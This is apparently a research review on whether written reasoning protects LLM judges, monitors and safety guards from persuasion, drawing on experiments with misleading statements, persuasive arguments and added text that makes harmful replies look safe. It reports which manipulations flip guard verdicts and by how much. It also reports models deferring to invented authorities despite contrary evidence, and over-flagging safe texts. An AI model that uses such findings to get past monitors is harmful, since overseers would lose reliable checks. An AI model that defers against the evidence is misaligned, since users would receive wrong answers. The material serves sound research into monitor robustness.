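Tu and colleagues tested what the judges were responding to by interrupting the reasoning with true but irrelevant statements. Almost every judge then accepted fewer answers, although the answers hadn't changed. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% when the interruption came at the beginning of the reasoning, and to 39% when it came at the end. Using false statements instead usually lowered acceptance further. The judges thus trusted smooth reasoning somewhat, whether or not it supported the answer.

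To save computation, Tu and colleagues had the judges give a verdict without reasoning first, and the weak judges were still misled. So planted reasoning can change a verdict even when the judge produces no trace of its own, which means the first sum in the equation can be large by itself. The experiment doesn't show whether producing a trace would have made the judges easier to mislead.

Other experiments confirm that supplied reasons are persuasive, but they too don't show that deliberation is responsible. Zhao and colleagues found that when one model tried to persuade another, showing the persuader's thinking raised persuasion rates by 21 points on average. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, giving each an image, a question and an answer. The models rejected 42% of wrong answers that came without an explanation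 and 30% of those that came with an ordinary one. Deliberately persuasive arguments had no greater effect than ordinary explanations. *Persuasion Attacks Can Decrease Effectiveness of CoT Monitoring* (2026) reported that monitors approved more policy violations when they could read the reasoning of an agent arguing for the violations, but the experiment did not vary whether the monitors themselves reasoned.

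Cai and colleagues also tested how closely an explanation has to fit the answer. Empty text in the form of an explanation made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation taken from a different item made them much more likely to. Judges' trust therefore depended on whether the explanation supported the particular answer. Supporting explanations raised acceptance of correct answers almost as much as of wrong ones. They mainly lowered the judges' threshold for accepting an answer, and didn't make the judges clearly better or worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

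### Switching reasoning on and off in one model

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, ran the kind of comparison needed to test this view. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B, that can answer with or without a thinking stage. The models answered 6,828 multiple-choice questions on school subjects. Some versions of each question came with one or two short statements of background knowledge, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to be helpful, irrelevant or misleading. The misleading statements were on the right topic but contradicted the lesson the question came from.

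| Accuracy | Question alone | With two misleading statements | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 86.4% | 74.9% | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 96.2% | 77.0% | 19.2 |
| Hunyuan-7B, thinking off | 70.1% | 63.6% | 6.5 |
| Hunyuan-7B, thinking on | 83.1% | 62.5% | 20.6 |

The difference between the two losses is the quantity *D* from the four-cell comparison, which is 7.7 points for Qwen and 14.1 for Hunyuan. Both are positive, as the view predicts. The thinking mode's higher starting accuracy doesn't fully explain them, because that mode also lost a larger share of its initially correct answers (20% versus 13% without thinking for Qwen, and 25% versus 9% for Hunyuan).

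Even so, thinking rarely made the final answers less accurate. Its benefit for Qwen shrank from 9.9 points on the question alone to 2.2 points with two misleading statements. For Hunyuan, a benefit of 13 points became a loss of 1.1, the only one of 26 combinations of model and condition in which accuracy was lower with thinking than without it. The thinking mode therefore resembles Monitor B in the earlier example, which was argued out of more correct verdicts than the other monitor but was still better overall. A model that accepts a false premise will often reach the same wrong answer with or without thinking, so misleading statements can remove the advantage of thinking without making it a disadvantage.

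When a helpful statement accompanied the misleading one, thinking kept most of its benefit, at 7.3 points for Qwen and 8.9 for Hunyuan. If a monitor receives a written policy along with the case, the policy might serve as the helpful statement. But the models in *Thinking in a Crowd* were answering questions, not judging someone else's text, and the prompt gave them no reason to distrust the background knowledge. The misleading statements were also false claims of fact, so they are more like the note saying that the manager approved the dinner than the restaurant's paragraph about normal business costs.

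*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested each of five small models with two grading prompts for comparing pairs of summaries. One prompt asked for a direct verdict, and the other told the model to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The researchers then padded one summary or gave it a more confident tone. Padding moved verdicts towards the altered summary by 4 to 11 points with the direct prompt and by 9 to 14 points with the criteria prompt. The results for a confident tone were almost the same. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that a criterion such as fluency gives the model an opportunity to reward an assertive tone, which would be a specific way for structured reasoning to backfire.

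These results are weak support, though. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and the prompt they print for the criteria condition asks for the verdict before the explanation. If the models followed that order, they wrote no reasoning before giving a verdict, and the experiment only compared two instructions. A third procedure, in which the judge had to write down evidence before scoring, moved verdicts by 2 points at most. It required the most writing of the three, so the amount of deliberation alone can't explain the results.

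Two further comparisons found that reasoning didn't consistently make models easier to persuade. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much sources influenced models with thinking on and off. Models trusted sources that described their methods plausibly, even when the statistics were impossible, and thinking didn't correct this in any model. With thinking on, such sources had slightly more influence on Claude Sonnet and Opus (by 0.04 on the paper's index) but less on Claude Haiku. Cai and colleagues asked their judges to reason before giving a verdict in one variant of their test. Across this and several other changes of format, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 8 to 15% of the scale, compared with about 14% under the original procedure. In some experiments, thinking made models harder to mislead. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found that it made them up to 10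 points less susceptible to incorrect persuasion on objective tasks.

*Thinking in a Crowd* is the only study that both isolates deliberation and clearly supports this view. It ran the same models with the thinking stage on and off. *Trust, but Don't Verify* and the reasoning-first variant of Cai and colleagues also isolate deliberation, but their results were mixed or were similar with and without it. The prompts of Tapwal and colleagues may not have produced any deliberation before the verdict. THEATER doesn't isolate deliberation, because its reasoning and standard models differ in training and often in size and developer. Tu and colleagues varied only what their judges read. None of the experiments that isolate deliberation had a monitor rule on whether a request or an action was safe.

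## The case that deliberation protects a monitor

Deliberation can protect a monitor that uses its reasoning trace to check what it has read. For example, an expense checker that finds no exception for full restaurants in the policy can reject the claim without deciding whether the employee's note is true. A single-pass classifier has less room for such a check because it does a fixed amount of computation on a text of a given length before returning a label. A model that reasons in writing can record an intermediate result and use it in the next step.

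This protection can appear in both sums of the equation for an argument's effect. The first sum shrinks if the verdict follows from a conclusion the monitor has already written, because the argument then has less direct influence on the verdict. The second sum is negative if reading an argument for approval makes the monitor more likely to write traces that end in rejection.

If checking is what protects a monitor, it should help most when the monitor can work out the answer without relying on the argument, as in arithmetic or a rule with clear terms. It should help little on matters of taste, and not at all in models too weak to do it.

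### Resisting another model's argument

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao and colleagues had seven models, in ten configurations, try to persuade one another. Three of the models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B) can run with or without thinking. In the factual test, the persuader had to argue for an assigned wrong answer to an exam question. The other model read the argument as a fellow participant's and replied with a single letter, so with thinking off it wrote nothing before answering.

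The persuader argued for a wrong answer to questions that the model had first answered correctly, and the persuasion rate is the share of these questions on which the model switched to that answer. Turning on the model's thinking mode lowered the persuasion rate by 3.4 percentage points on average when the persuader sent only its argument. When the persuader also sent its reasoning trace, which made it much more persuasive, thinking lowered the rate by 10.4 points. Asking ordinary models to think step by step also helped, but less than a trained thinking mode did.

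Some of this may be luck, because Zhao and colleagues counted a first answer as correct after one attempt, and a model that isn't thinking probably guesses more often. But luck should add about the same amount to both results, so it can account for at most 3.4 of the 10.4 points, unless thinking made models easier to persuade with the shorter messages.

The protection is less clear on matters of opinion. In a supplementary test, models rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured what fraction of the distance to the persuader's position each model moved. They highlight one case, in which Hunyuan-7B moved 0.53 of the distance with thinking and 0.87 without. Against the other three persuaders, it moved 0.86, 0.87 and 0.79 with thinking, and 0.90, 0.90 and 0.79 without.

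Hunyuan-7B was also tested in *Thinking in a Crowd*, where misleading statements reduced its number of correct answers far more with thinking on than off. The results may differ because that experiment presented the false material as background knowledge for the question, while here it came as another participant's opinion. A model might check a claim it can attribute to someone, but reason from background knowledge without checking it. This is only a guess, since neither experiment varied the label alone, but it matters for monitors because a designer can choose how to label the interested party's text.

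A model's reasoning can go wrong even when the source of an argument is labelled. Zhao and colleagues print the trace of a model asked which animals' influenza viruses have caused most pandemics. The persuader argued for humans, because a virus becomes pandemic only once it has adapted to them. The model repeated this point, began to treat the question as asking where pandemics take hold, and answered "humans".

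### Accuracy and stability in small judges

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Each model chose the better of two answers and saw every pair in both orders. The items came from RewardBench, a public benchmark. Its categories include safety, where the judge decides which reply handles a request better, and reasoning, which covers mathematics and programming. The researchers also tried several aids for the models with thinking off, including a written rubric for each kind of item.

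| Accuracy | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, thinking off | 51.5% | 65.8% | 77.1% |
| Reasoning, thinking on | 70.3% | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| Safety, thinking off | 47.8% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| Safety, thinking on | 48.1% | 71.7% | 87.7% |
| Safety, thinking off, with rubric | 44.0% | 84.5% | 95.3% |

Thinking added about 20 points on reasoning problems at every size, but on safety it added almost nothing for the two smaller models and 3.5 points for the largest, the 4B model. In that model, thinking corrected a wrong verdict on 6.2% of safety items and made a correct verdict wrong on 2.7%. The rubric helped the two larger models much more than thinking did. Jayarao and colleagues think this is because safety judgments depend on specific criteria that the rubric spells out, such as what a proper refusal contains and when a refusal is excessive. They report no result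 for the rubric and thinking together, although an operator could easily use both.

Thinking also raised total computation on safety items by only 34 to 50%, while giving the judge seven worked examples multiplied it by seven to nine. Na's estimate of a hundredfold increase is higher because it compares a reasoning guard with a much smaller encoder, whereas here the same model runs in both modes and has to read two full answers either way. The delay can still grow more than the computation, because a model reads its input in parallel but writes a reasoning trace one token at a time.

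To test stability, Jayarao and colleagues altered 1,000 sampled items in six ways and measured how often the 4B model kept its verdict.

| Verdicts unchanged | All categories, thinking off | All categories, thinking on | Safety, thinking off | Safety, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in reverse order | 83.4% | 91.3% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Claim that most people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% | 90.3% | 93.7% |
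| Answer attributed to a named model or an expert | 91.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
| Answer attributed to a demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 89.2% | 93.8% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Worse answer made longer | 73.9% | 83.5% | not tested | not tested |

In every row, verdicts changed less often on average with thinking on. But these are raw rates, with no measure of how often verdicts change by chance, so I use the row for an irrelevant sentence as a rough control. The majority claim changed 2.6 percentage points more verdicts than the irrelevant sentence did with thinking off, and 2.0 points more with thinking on. Thinking therefore seems to make verdicts more stable in general, and to add little resistance specifically to being told what other people think. The safety items give better support to the view that deliberation protects a monitor, since the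 same difference falls from about three points to almost nothing, but there are at most a few hundred of them.

### Where the protection fails

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two reasoning models with closely related models that don't reason at length. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70B with Llama 3.3-70B, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces to make R1-70B. They also tested GPT-4o, without a paired model. The models judged 100 items from each of four preference datasets and four sets of exam questions. The researchers added either a false claim that most people favour a wrong answer, or an invented expert or publication supporting one. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, averaged over the four datasets of each kind.

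| Change in accuracy | Majority claim, preferences | Majority claim, exam questions | Cited authority, preferences | Cited authority, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −33 | −3 | 0 | −22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −21 | −2 | +3 | −11 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | −37 | +1 | −1 | −14 |
| R1-70B (reasoning) | −28 | −3 | +3 | −20 |
| GPT-4o | −7 | −1 | +5 | −7 |

Wang, Lou and colleagues write that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority claims, but in both pairs the reasoning model lost less accuracy on preferences than its relative did. It still lost 20 points or more. GPT-4o, which wrote no long trace, lost far less than any of the others, so something else in how OpenAI built it helped more than reasoning did.

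The results for cited authorities, when broken down by subject, best fit the idea that reasoning helps a model check claims. With an invented authority, V3 lost 27 points in mathematics and R1 only 3, and in chemistry they lost 31 and 13. In history and psychology, their losses were within a point of each other. R1 can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and so detect that the authority is wrong. For a history question, it has to rely on facts learned in training, and a reasoning trace doesn't add to those. The smaller pair fits this explanation less well, because R1-70B lost more than Llama 3.3 overall, with its largest losses in history and psychology.

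A monitor can also run the check and then ignore the result. In one trace that Wang, Lou and colleagues summarise, R1 considered a question about the emancipation of Russian serfs and found evidence against the answer a fictional Harvard professor endorsed. It then expressed reluctance to contradict the professor and chose that answer anyway.

Small differences in this table mean little. Without any added cue, R1-70B scored 37% in mathematics in one test and 57% in another. For both reasoning models, the published results for majority claims are also identical in history and psychology, probably because of a copying error. But the contrast between V3 and R1 in mathematics is large and agrees with THEATER's results for chemistry.

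A judge can also resist persuasion because it isn't following the arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* raises this possibility about its own measure, the share of legal cases won by the more successful of two advocates. A judge that decided at random would look impossible to persuade. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the more successful advocate won 69.5% of cases on average with thinking on and 65.2% with it off. By this measure, thinking made the model slightly easier to persuade, but thinking may only have helped it recognise the stronger argument. The exam questions are a safer guide for monitors because the argument in them always supports a wrong answer.

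### Nine additions and eight judges

Unlike the experiments above, *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) asked a judge whether a text was harmful. The researchers took 600 replies from a public collection of attempts to make chatbots misbehave. In half of them the chatbot had complied with a harmful request, and in half it had refused. They placed one of nine fixed pieces of text before or after each reply and left the reply itself unchanged. Five of these additions were tone-only, meaning they commented on the reply without asserting anything new, and four were claim-adding. Six made harmful replies sound safer, and three made refusals sound dangerous.

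For each judge, Zhou and colleagues calculated the flip rate among replies that the judge had originally classified correctly. They measured the noise floor by having each judge score the same replies three times and counting how often the three verdicts differed. The table shows the results for harmful replies. It omits the eighth judge, a keyword rule, which never flipped on them but called every refusal unsafe after one of the claim-adding additions.

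| Judge | Writes reasoning first | Highest flip rate, tone-only | Highest flip rate, claim-adding | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | No | 4.8% | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, strict prompt | No | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | No | 1.7% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | No | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | No | 3.6% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
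| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Yes | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The two guard models provide the most direct support for the view that deliberation protects a monitor. One added claim led Llama Guard 4 to pass 34 of the 277 harmful replies it had caught. Nearly all of these errors recurred each time the researchers repeated the test, so chance doesn't explain them. The reasoning guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, changed at most one verdict on harmful replies and up to 1.2% of its verdicts on refusals under any addition. Both changes are below its noise floor.

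The chat models make the comparison harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues limited them to 16 tokens of output, enough for a verdict but not for any reasoning, while the reasoning guard had 4,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still almost as stable as the reasoning guard, and the 0.1-point difference between them on harmful replies amounts to less than one reply. With the same written instructions, the four chat models ranged from 0.4% to 19.9% under the addition that worked best on GPT-4o-mini. A judge can therefore be very stable without writing any reasoning, and the choice of model matters a great deal.

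The grading prompt matters about as much. The general prompt already included an instruction to assess content and not tone, and a warning about the kind of reply this addition imitates. GPT-4o-mini still changed its verdict on 19.9% of the harmful replies it had caught. With a shorter prompt, which instructed it to ignore tone and framing and grade only whether the reply contained specific, actionable harmful content, the rate fell to 1.7%, a reduction of more than nine-tenths without any added reasoning. Under two of the three additions, the stricter prompt made the model slightly more likely to change its verdict on refusals, but those rates stayed below 2.5%.

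Two of the tone-only additions each led Claude Haiku 4.5 to catch ten harmful replies it had originally missed, and to miss none it had caught. Two people checked a sample of 100 flips, drawn from all the judges that had any, and confirmed 90 as errors. In the other ten, the reply was labelled as a refusal but contained usable harmful content.

Zhou and colleagues used short, fixed additions that didn't respond to the judge's reasoning. The replies came from four old chatbots, and about 60% of the replies broke off mid-sentence. The reasoning guard was stable under these conditions, but that doesn't show how it would perform against an argument written for the particular case or a person who repeatedly challenged its verdict.

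### Separating reasoning from the rest of the guard

The two guards differ in their training and instructions as well as in whether they reason. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout to classify content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a reasoning model with separate training for safety classification. It received the general grading prompt, including the warning, as its policy, while Llama Guard 4 received only the request and the reply in its usual format. Given how a change of prompt affected GPT-4o-mini, the difference in instructions alone might explain much of the gap.

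Llama Guard 4 is also a poor representative of guards that don't reason. *RealGuard* (2026) tested how well guards detect harmful replies, and Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 64.4, which combines the share of harmful replies a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Qwen3Guard-4B, which also classifies directly and is a third of the size, scored 81.1. Na similarly complains that the published gains of reasoning guards mix the effect of reasoning with those of architecture, scale, data and training objective.

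Accuracy figures from *CourtGuard* (2026) suggest that a guard's training can matter more than a request to reason. On one set of 850 items, the open model gpt-oss-20b was right 73.4% of the time as an ordinary judge and 78.8% as a reasoning judge. The version that OpenAI had trained as a safeguard was right 91.9% of the time. These figures measure accuracy without any attempt at persuasion.

Lin, You and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison in *Reflect-Guard*. They trained Llama Guard 3 on 1,000 examples in two ways, once to give only a label and once to write a short analysis first. One set of test prompts contained harmful requests disguised with devices such as fictional settings, along with harmless requests that used similar devices. The original guard caught 51.3% of the disguised harmful prompts. Training on labels alone raised this to 84.5%, and training on written analyses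 raised it to 92.1%. Asking the original guard to reflect, without further training, did not help.

The guard's extra 7.6 points came with more false alarms, so they may not show protection against framing. The published rates imply that the disguised set held about 341 harmful prompts and 455 harmless ones. The version that wrote an analysis caught about 26 more of the harmful prompts than the version trained on labels, but wrongly blocked about 51 more of the harmless ones. It flagged disguised prompts more often, but was not clearly better at distinguishing the harmful ones from the harmless ones. It also caught fewer undisguised harmful prompts than the label-trained version.

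The gain also depended on GPT-4o-mini seeing the correct label when it wrote the training analyses. When it wrote them without the label, the resulting guard caught 84.8% of the disguised harmful prompts, almost the same as with no analysis. When the reflecting guard missed a harmful prompt, its analysis typically concluded that the purpose was educational or benign, so the disguise had affected the reasoning as well as the verdict. Lin and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences may not recur.

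Researchers could remove most of the confounds in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of two guards by testing the reasoning guard alone at different levels of reasoning effort. *FinVault* (2026) notes that this guard has low, medium and high settings, so its weights could stay fixed while the amount of reasoning changes. If reasoning protects the guard, it should change its verdicts more often at the lower settings. The test would need stronger arguments than the nine additions, because a guard that changes at most one verdict has little room for improvement. The test would still lack a condition with no reasoning.

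An open model with a thinking switch can be run as two monitors that share the same weights and differ only in whether they think. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) did this with Qwen3-32B, which checked an agent's proposed actions before execution. The experiment didn't test persuasion, and thinking didn't help. As the sequences under review grew in length from two to eight, the verifier's score in a retail setting fell by 0.69 with thinking on and by about 0.22 with it off. In a second setting, thinking made no difference.

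The same arrangement could test Zhou and colleagues' additions, using both the general and the strict grading prompt in each mode. If thinking reduced flips under the general prompt but not the strict one, a better instruction could provide the same protection with less compute. If it reduced them under both, the case that thinking protects a monitor would be much stronger. The test would also need to include harmless replies, to detect the kind of trade-off that Lin and colleagues' guard showed.

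They would also need new replies, because those Zhou and colleagues used came from a public benchmark, and developers may have trained their guards on similar material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91% of prompts from public benchmarks but on only 34% of newly written ones. A guard trained on similar material may keep its verdicts under pressure because of that training rather than because it deliberates.

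## The case that written reasoning changes little

Those who think written reasoning changes little assume that a monitor writes its trace to match a verdict it has in effect already reached. If the monitor initially found the employee's note about full restaurants convincing, its trace would explain why the claim is reasonable, and otherwise it would explain why the note is irrelevant.

On this view, an argument that changes the monitor's first impression also changes the trace that follows, so the second sum in the equation for an argument's effect can be large even when the trace contributes nothing. The view is therefore also compatible with finding an argument's phrases in a trace, as Wang, Tang and colleagues did with DeepSeek-R1. Its distinctive prediction is that a monitor would usually give the same verdict without the trace, whether or not the input contained an argument. *D*, the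 effect of reasoning on persuadability, should then be close to zero.

### One guard trained with and without reasoning

The most direct support comes from the experiment in which Na introduced LeanGuard. Na trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with 1.24 billion parameters, on a corpus that GuardReasoner's developers had published for their own reasoning guard. Each of the 127,465 examples in the corpus has the correct labels and a reasoning trace leading to them. One version learned to write the trace and then the labels, and the other learned to write only the labels. Both went through the data once on the same schedule, and Na trained each version three times to see how much the results varied.

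On a set of public benchmarks, the version with reasoning had an average F1 of 81.35 and the version without it 81.42. This difference is negligible, because F1 had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 across repeated training runs. GuardReasoner's own model of the same size, which had more training, scored 82.05, and LeanGuard scored 82.90 without any reasoning. In T5, an older and smaller model, reasoning lowered F1 from 80.02 to 72.97. Na gives this result less weight because T5 may just be bad at continuing from text it has generated.

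Na concludes that reasoning doesn't help at three billion parameters either, but bases this on a comparison between GuardReasoner-3B and LeanGuard, which differ in much more than reasoning.

Equal F1 scores also don't show that the two versions gave the same verdicts, since they could disagree on many texts and still make equally many errors. To test how much the trace mattered, Na had a reasoning guard write new traces for the same texts, and the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of them. Na takes this as a sign that the guard had decided before it reasoned. But a guard that needs its reasoning could also give consistent verdicts, just as a person who needs paper for long multiplication gets the same answer almost every time. Resampling compares one trace with another, so it doesn't show whether the guard would have given the same verdict with no trace at all.

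*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025), a study from Apple, made that comparison. Without reasoning, an ordinary Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. With reasoning, it correctly passed 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 others. Although hundreds of verdicts changed, average accuracy moved only from 80.0% to 77.7%. It fell even though the model wrongly flagged fewer safe texts, which implies that the model also missed more harmful ones.

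### Whether a trace can add anything

Na also makes a theoretical argument. Let *X* be the text, *R* the trace and *Y* the correct label. The guard generates *R* from *X*, so *R* tells it nothing about *Y* that *X* doesn't already contain. In the notation of information theory,

*I(Y; R | X)* = 0.

In long multiplication, the intermediate digits also follow from the two numbers, but writing them down makes the product much easier to find. Na accepts this and says the argument is about information, not computation. The argument also doesn't apply to a monitor that looks things up while it reasons, as the Codex monitor can, because its trace may contain facts that weren't in the input.

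The case therefore depends on a second step, a limit on how often reasoning can correct the guard. Let *ŷ₀* be the verdict the guard would give from the text alone, and *ŷ* its verdict after reasoning. If the two differ on at most a share *ε* of texts, then reasoning can correct a wrong first verdict on at most that share. But a small share of texts can be a large share of the errors. If the first verdict were wrong on 15% of texts, an *ε* of 5% would let reasoning correct up to a third of the errors. The 5.08% that Na measured is also disagreement between traces, not between *ŷ₀* and *ŷ*, so the real *ε* could be larger.

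There is some reason to expect a small *ε* in this guard. Na points out that the traces in GuardReasoner's training data all support the correct label, and that a later training stage rewards traces whose verdict matches that label. Its training therefore includes few examples of traces that start wrong and recover, unlike that of a guard trained to argue for both verdicts.

### Looking for the verdict inside the model

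Researchers can also look for an early verdict with a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's internal activations. Na trained one on the guard's activations at the end of the trace and applied it to earlier points. The probe's confidence that the text was harmful averaged about 0.67 both near the beginning and at the end. Na concludes that the guard fixes its verdict before writing the trace. But an average can stay flat while the verdicts on individual texts move in opposite directions. A confidence of 0.67 is also low just before the guard gives its verdict, which suggests that the probe detects the verdict only roughly.

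A probe may also pick up the word a model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several possible answers and examined its activations just before it first named a wrong one. One probe identified the answer the model was about to name 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to identify the model's eventual answer, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. A guard's trace may well use words like "harmful" long before the verdict, so an early probe could be detecting the next mention of harm.

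Han and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3-8B on exam questions. Even before the trace had referred to any option, a probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next option the model would mention. The two experiments differed in model, task and type of probe, so Han and colleagues couldn't tell which of these explained the opposite results.

The best evidence that models decide before they write out their reasoning comes from Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They used a probe to predict whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a software tool in response to a request. Just before the first word of reasoning, the probe scored above 0.9 in every test, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its prediction at that point matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the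 time.

The researchers then altered the activations to push the models towards or away from calling a tool. The traces often included justifications for the new decision. For example, Qwen3-4B normally declined to play a song when its only tool was a volume control. After the push, its trace contained reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100.

When Esakkiraja and colleagues altered Qwen3-4B's activations at the strongest setting, they changed 26 to 62% of its decisions with thinking on and 18 to 29% with it off. If the trace only reported a decision the model had already made, the intervention should have worked equally well in both cases. Thinking may have increased the effect because the researchers kept altering the activations while the model wrote, so the intervention lasted longer when the trace was long. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the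 decision that existed before the trace.

Other models seem to decide late. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that chooses whether to act or abstain. For the first three-quarters of the trace, a probe predicted the decision with scores of 0.64 to 0.68, barely above the 0.63 achieved from the input text alone. By the end, the score rose to 0.976.

Difficulty may explain some of this disagreement. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They used probes, and they also cut traces off partway and made the model answer immediately. On MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly test recall, both methods recovered the final answer early. On harder science questions, both methods began near chance and improved gradually as the trace went on. This contrast between easier and harder questions was weaker in gpt-oss-120b.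 Stopping the trace once the probe was confident shortened it by up to 80% on the easier questions and up to 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

Standard moderation tests may be more like the recall questions. Na found that LeanGuard could match GuardReasoner-1B after reading only the first 512 tokens of each text, and that a single number computed from its activations separated harmful from harmless texts well. But a clever justification probably makes a harmful request harder to classify, so the reasoning trace might start to matter when someone is trying to persuade the monitor.

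### Reasoning and confidence

Accuracy at a model's default threshold can hide a large change in its scores. When Na set thresholds that allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless texts, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful texts and a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. These guards differ in size and architecture, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of reasoning. Chegini and colleagues tested each of several models with reasoning on and off, using nine sets of safety texts. The first model in the table was trained on the GuardReasoner corpus, and the other three are general reasoning models.

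| Model | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Recall at 1% false alarms, off | Recall at 1% false alarms, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, trained as a guard | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% | 82.4% | 39.8% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |

In the three general models, reasoning changed accuracy by less than two points, as the view predicts. But it lowered recall at the strict threshold by between 18 and 26 points in all four models. Reasoning pushed their scores towards 0 or 1, including on texts they got wrong, so raising the threshold removed many correct alarms along with the false ones.

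Chegini and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one safe text, the probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end, and the average over false alarms also rose steadily. Some of that rise is inevitable, because the researchers selected texts that ended up with the wrong label. Still, the model would have passed the first text if it had ruled immediately, so that error can't have been settled before it started reasoning.

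This polarisation could make persuasion harder to notice. An operator might send uncertain verdicts to a person for review, but a reasoning monitor misled by an argument would often give its wrong verdict with near certainty. None of these tests included misleading arguments, so they don't measure how often this would happen.

Reasoning was more useful when a model had to check an answer against a document. It raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 60.2% to 89.5% on questions about financial reports, and from 54.7% to 80.4% on DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic. But on medical research questions, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 83.7%. Checking an expense claim against a written policy is more like this task than like spotting abusive messages, so the finding that reasoning barely affects moderation accuracy may not extend to monitors that apply detailed policies.

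### The same blind spot with thinking on and off

A model that can check a claim may still not do so. *Trust, but Don't Verify* showed models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate. One source, an analyst, described a plausible method and sometimes added an impossible statistic, such as a margin of error more than 50 times too small for the sample.

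When shown this claim on its own and asked for a statistical review, all six models identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. But in the chat, impossible statistics added about 74% as much to the analyst's influence as valid ones did, averaged over three topics.

As noted earlier, thinking didn't correct this in any of the models that could run with it on or off (Qwen3-32B and three versions of Claude 4.5). It did change how much they trusted the analyst in general. On an index where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means adopting the analyst's number, describing a method raised the analyst's influence on Qwen3-32B by 0.11 with thinking off and 0.24 with it on. The effect grew because thinking made the model discount bare claims but didn't change its trust in claims that came with a method.

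Models that notice a flaw often accept the conclusion anyway. In the retention example, each model questioned the impossible margin of error in between 12% and 29% of its traces. In between 48% and 77% of those traces, the model still endorsed the analyst. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious and then gave the analyst's figure significant weight.

Instructions may account for some of the gap between the two settings, because only the first prompt asked for a review of the statistics. *Trust, but Don't Verify* tested this by telling models in the chat setting to check that each source's statistics were consistent. It concludes that such instructions produce general scepticism, as they did in most models. In Claude Opus 4.5, however, the instruction reduced the influence of impossible statistics by 0.24 and of valid ones by only 0.05. A general instruction to think critically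 barely changed the influence of impossible statistics on that model.

These results fit the view that a model's training and instructions matter more than whether it writes out its reasoning. They also weaken the case that reasoning protects a monitor by giving it room to check claims, since these models had the room and ability to do so but rarely rejected the source. However, the task was to estimate a number from conflicting sources, and a monitor applying a rule may check more carefully.

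### Stable verdicts can still be persuadable

Na bases the description of LeanGuard as robust on a test of errors in training data. When Na reversed 30% of the training labels, LeanGuard's F1 fell only from 83.04 to 80.56. The test included no reasoning guard and added no justifications to the texts under review, so a guard that does well on it can still be misled by a bad justification.

Resampling doesn't test persuasion either. An expense checker might reject the dinner claim in 19 of 20 runs without the note about full restaurants, and approve it in 19 of 20 with the note. Its verdict would be very stable in both conditions, even though the note had persuaded it. Llama Guard 4's errors in Zhou and colleagues' experiments were similarly repeatable. If gpt-oss-safeguard's stability in the same experiments came from its training, that would fit the view that reasoning changes little.

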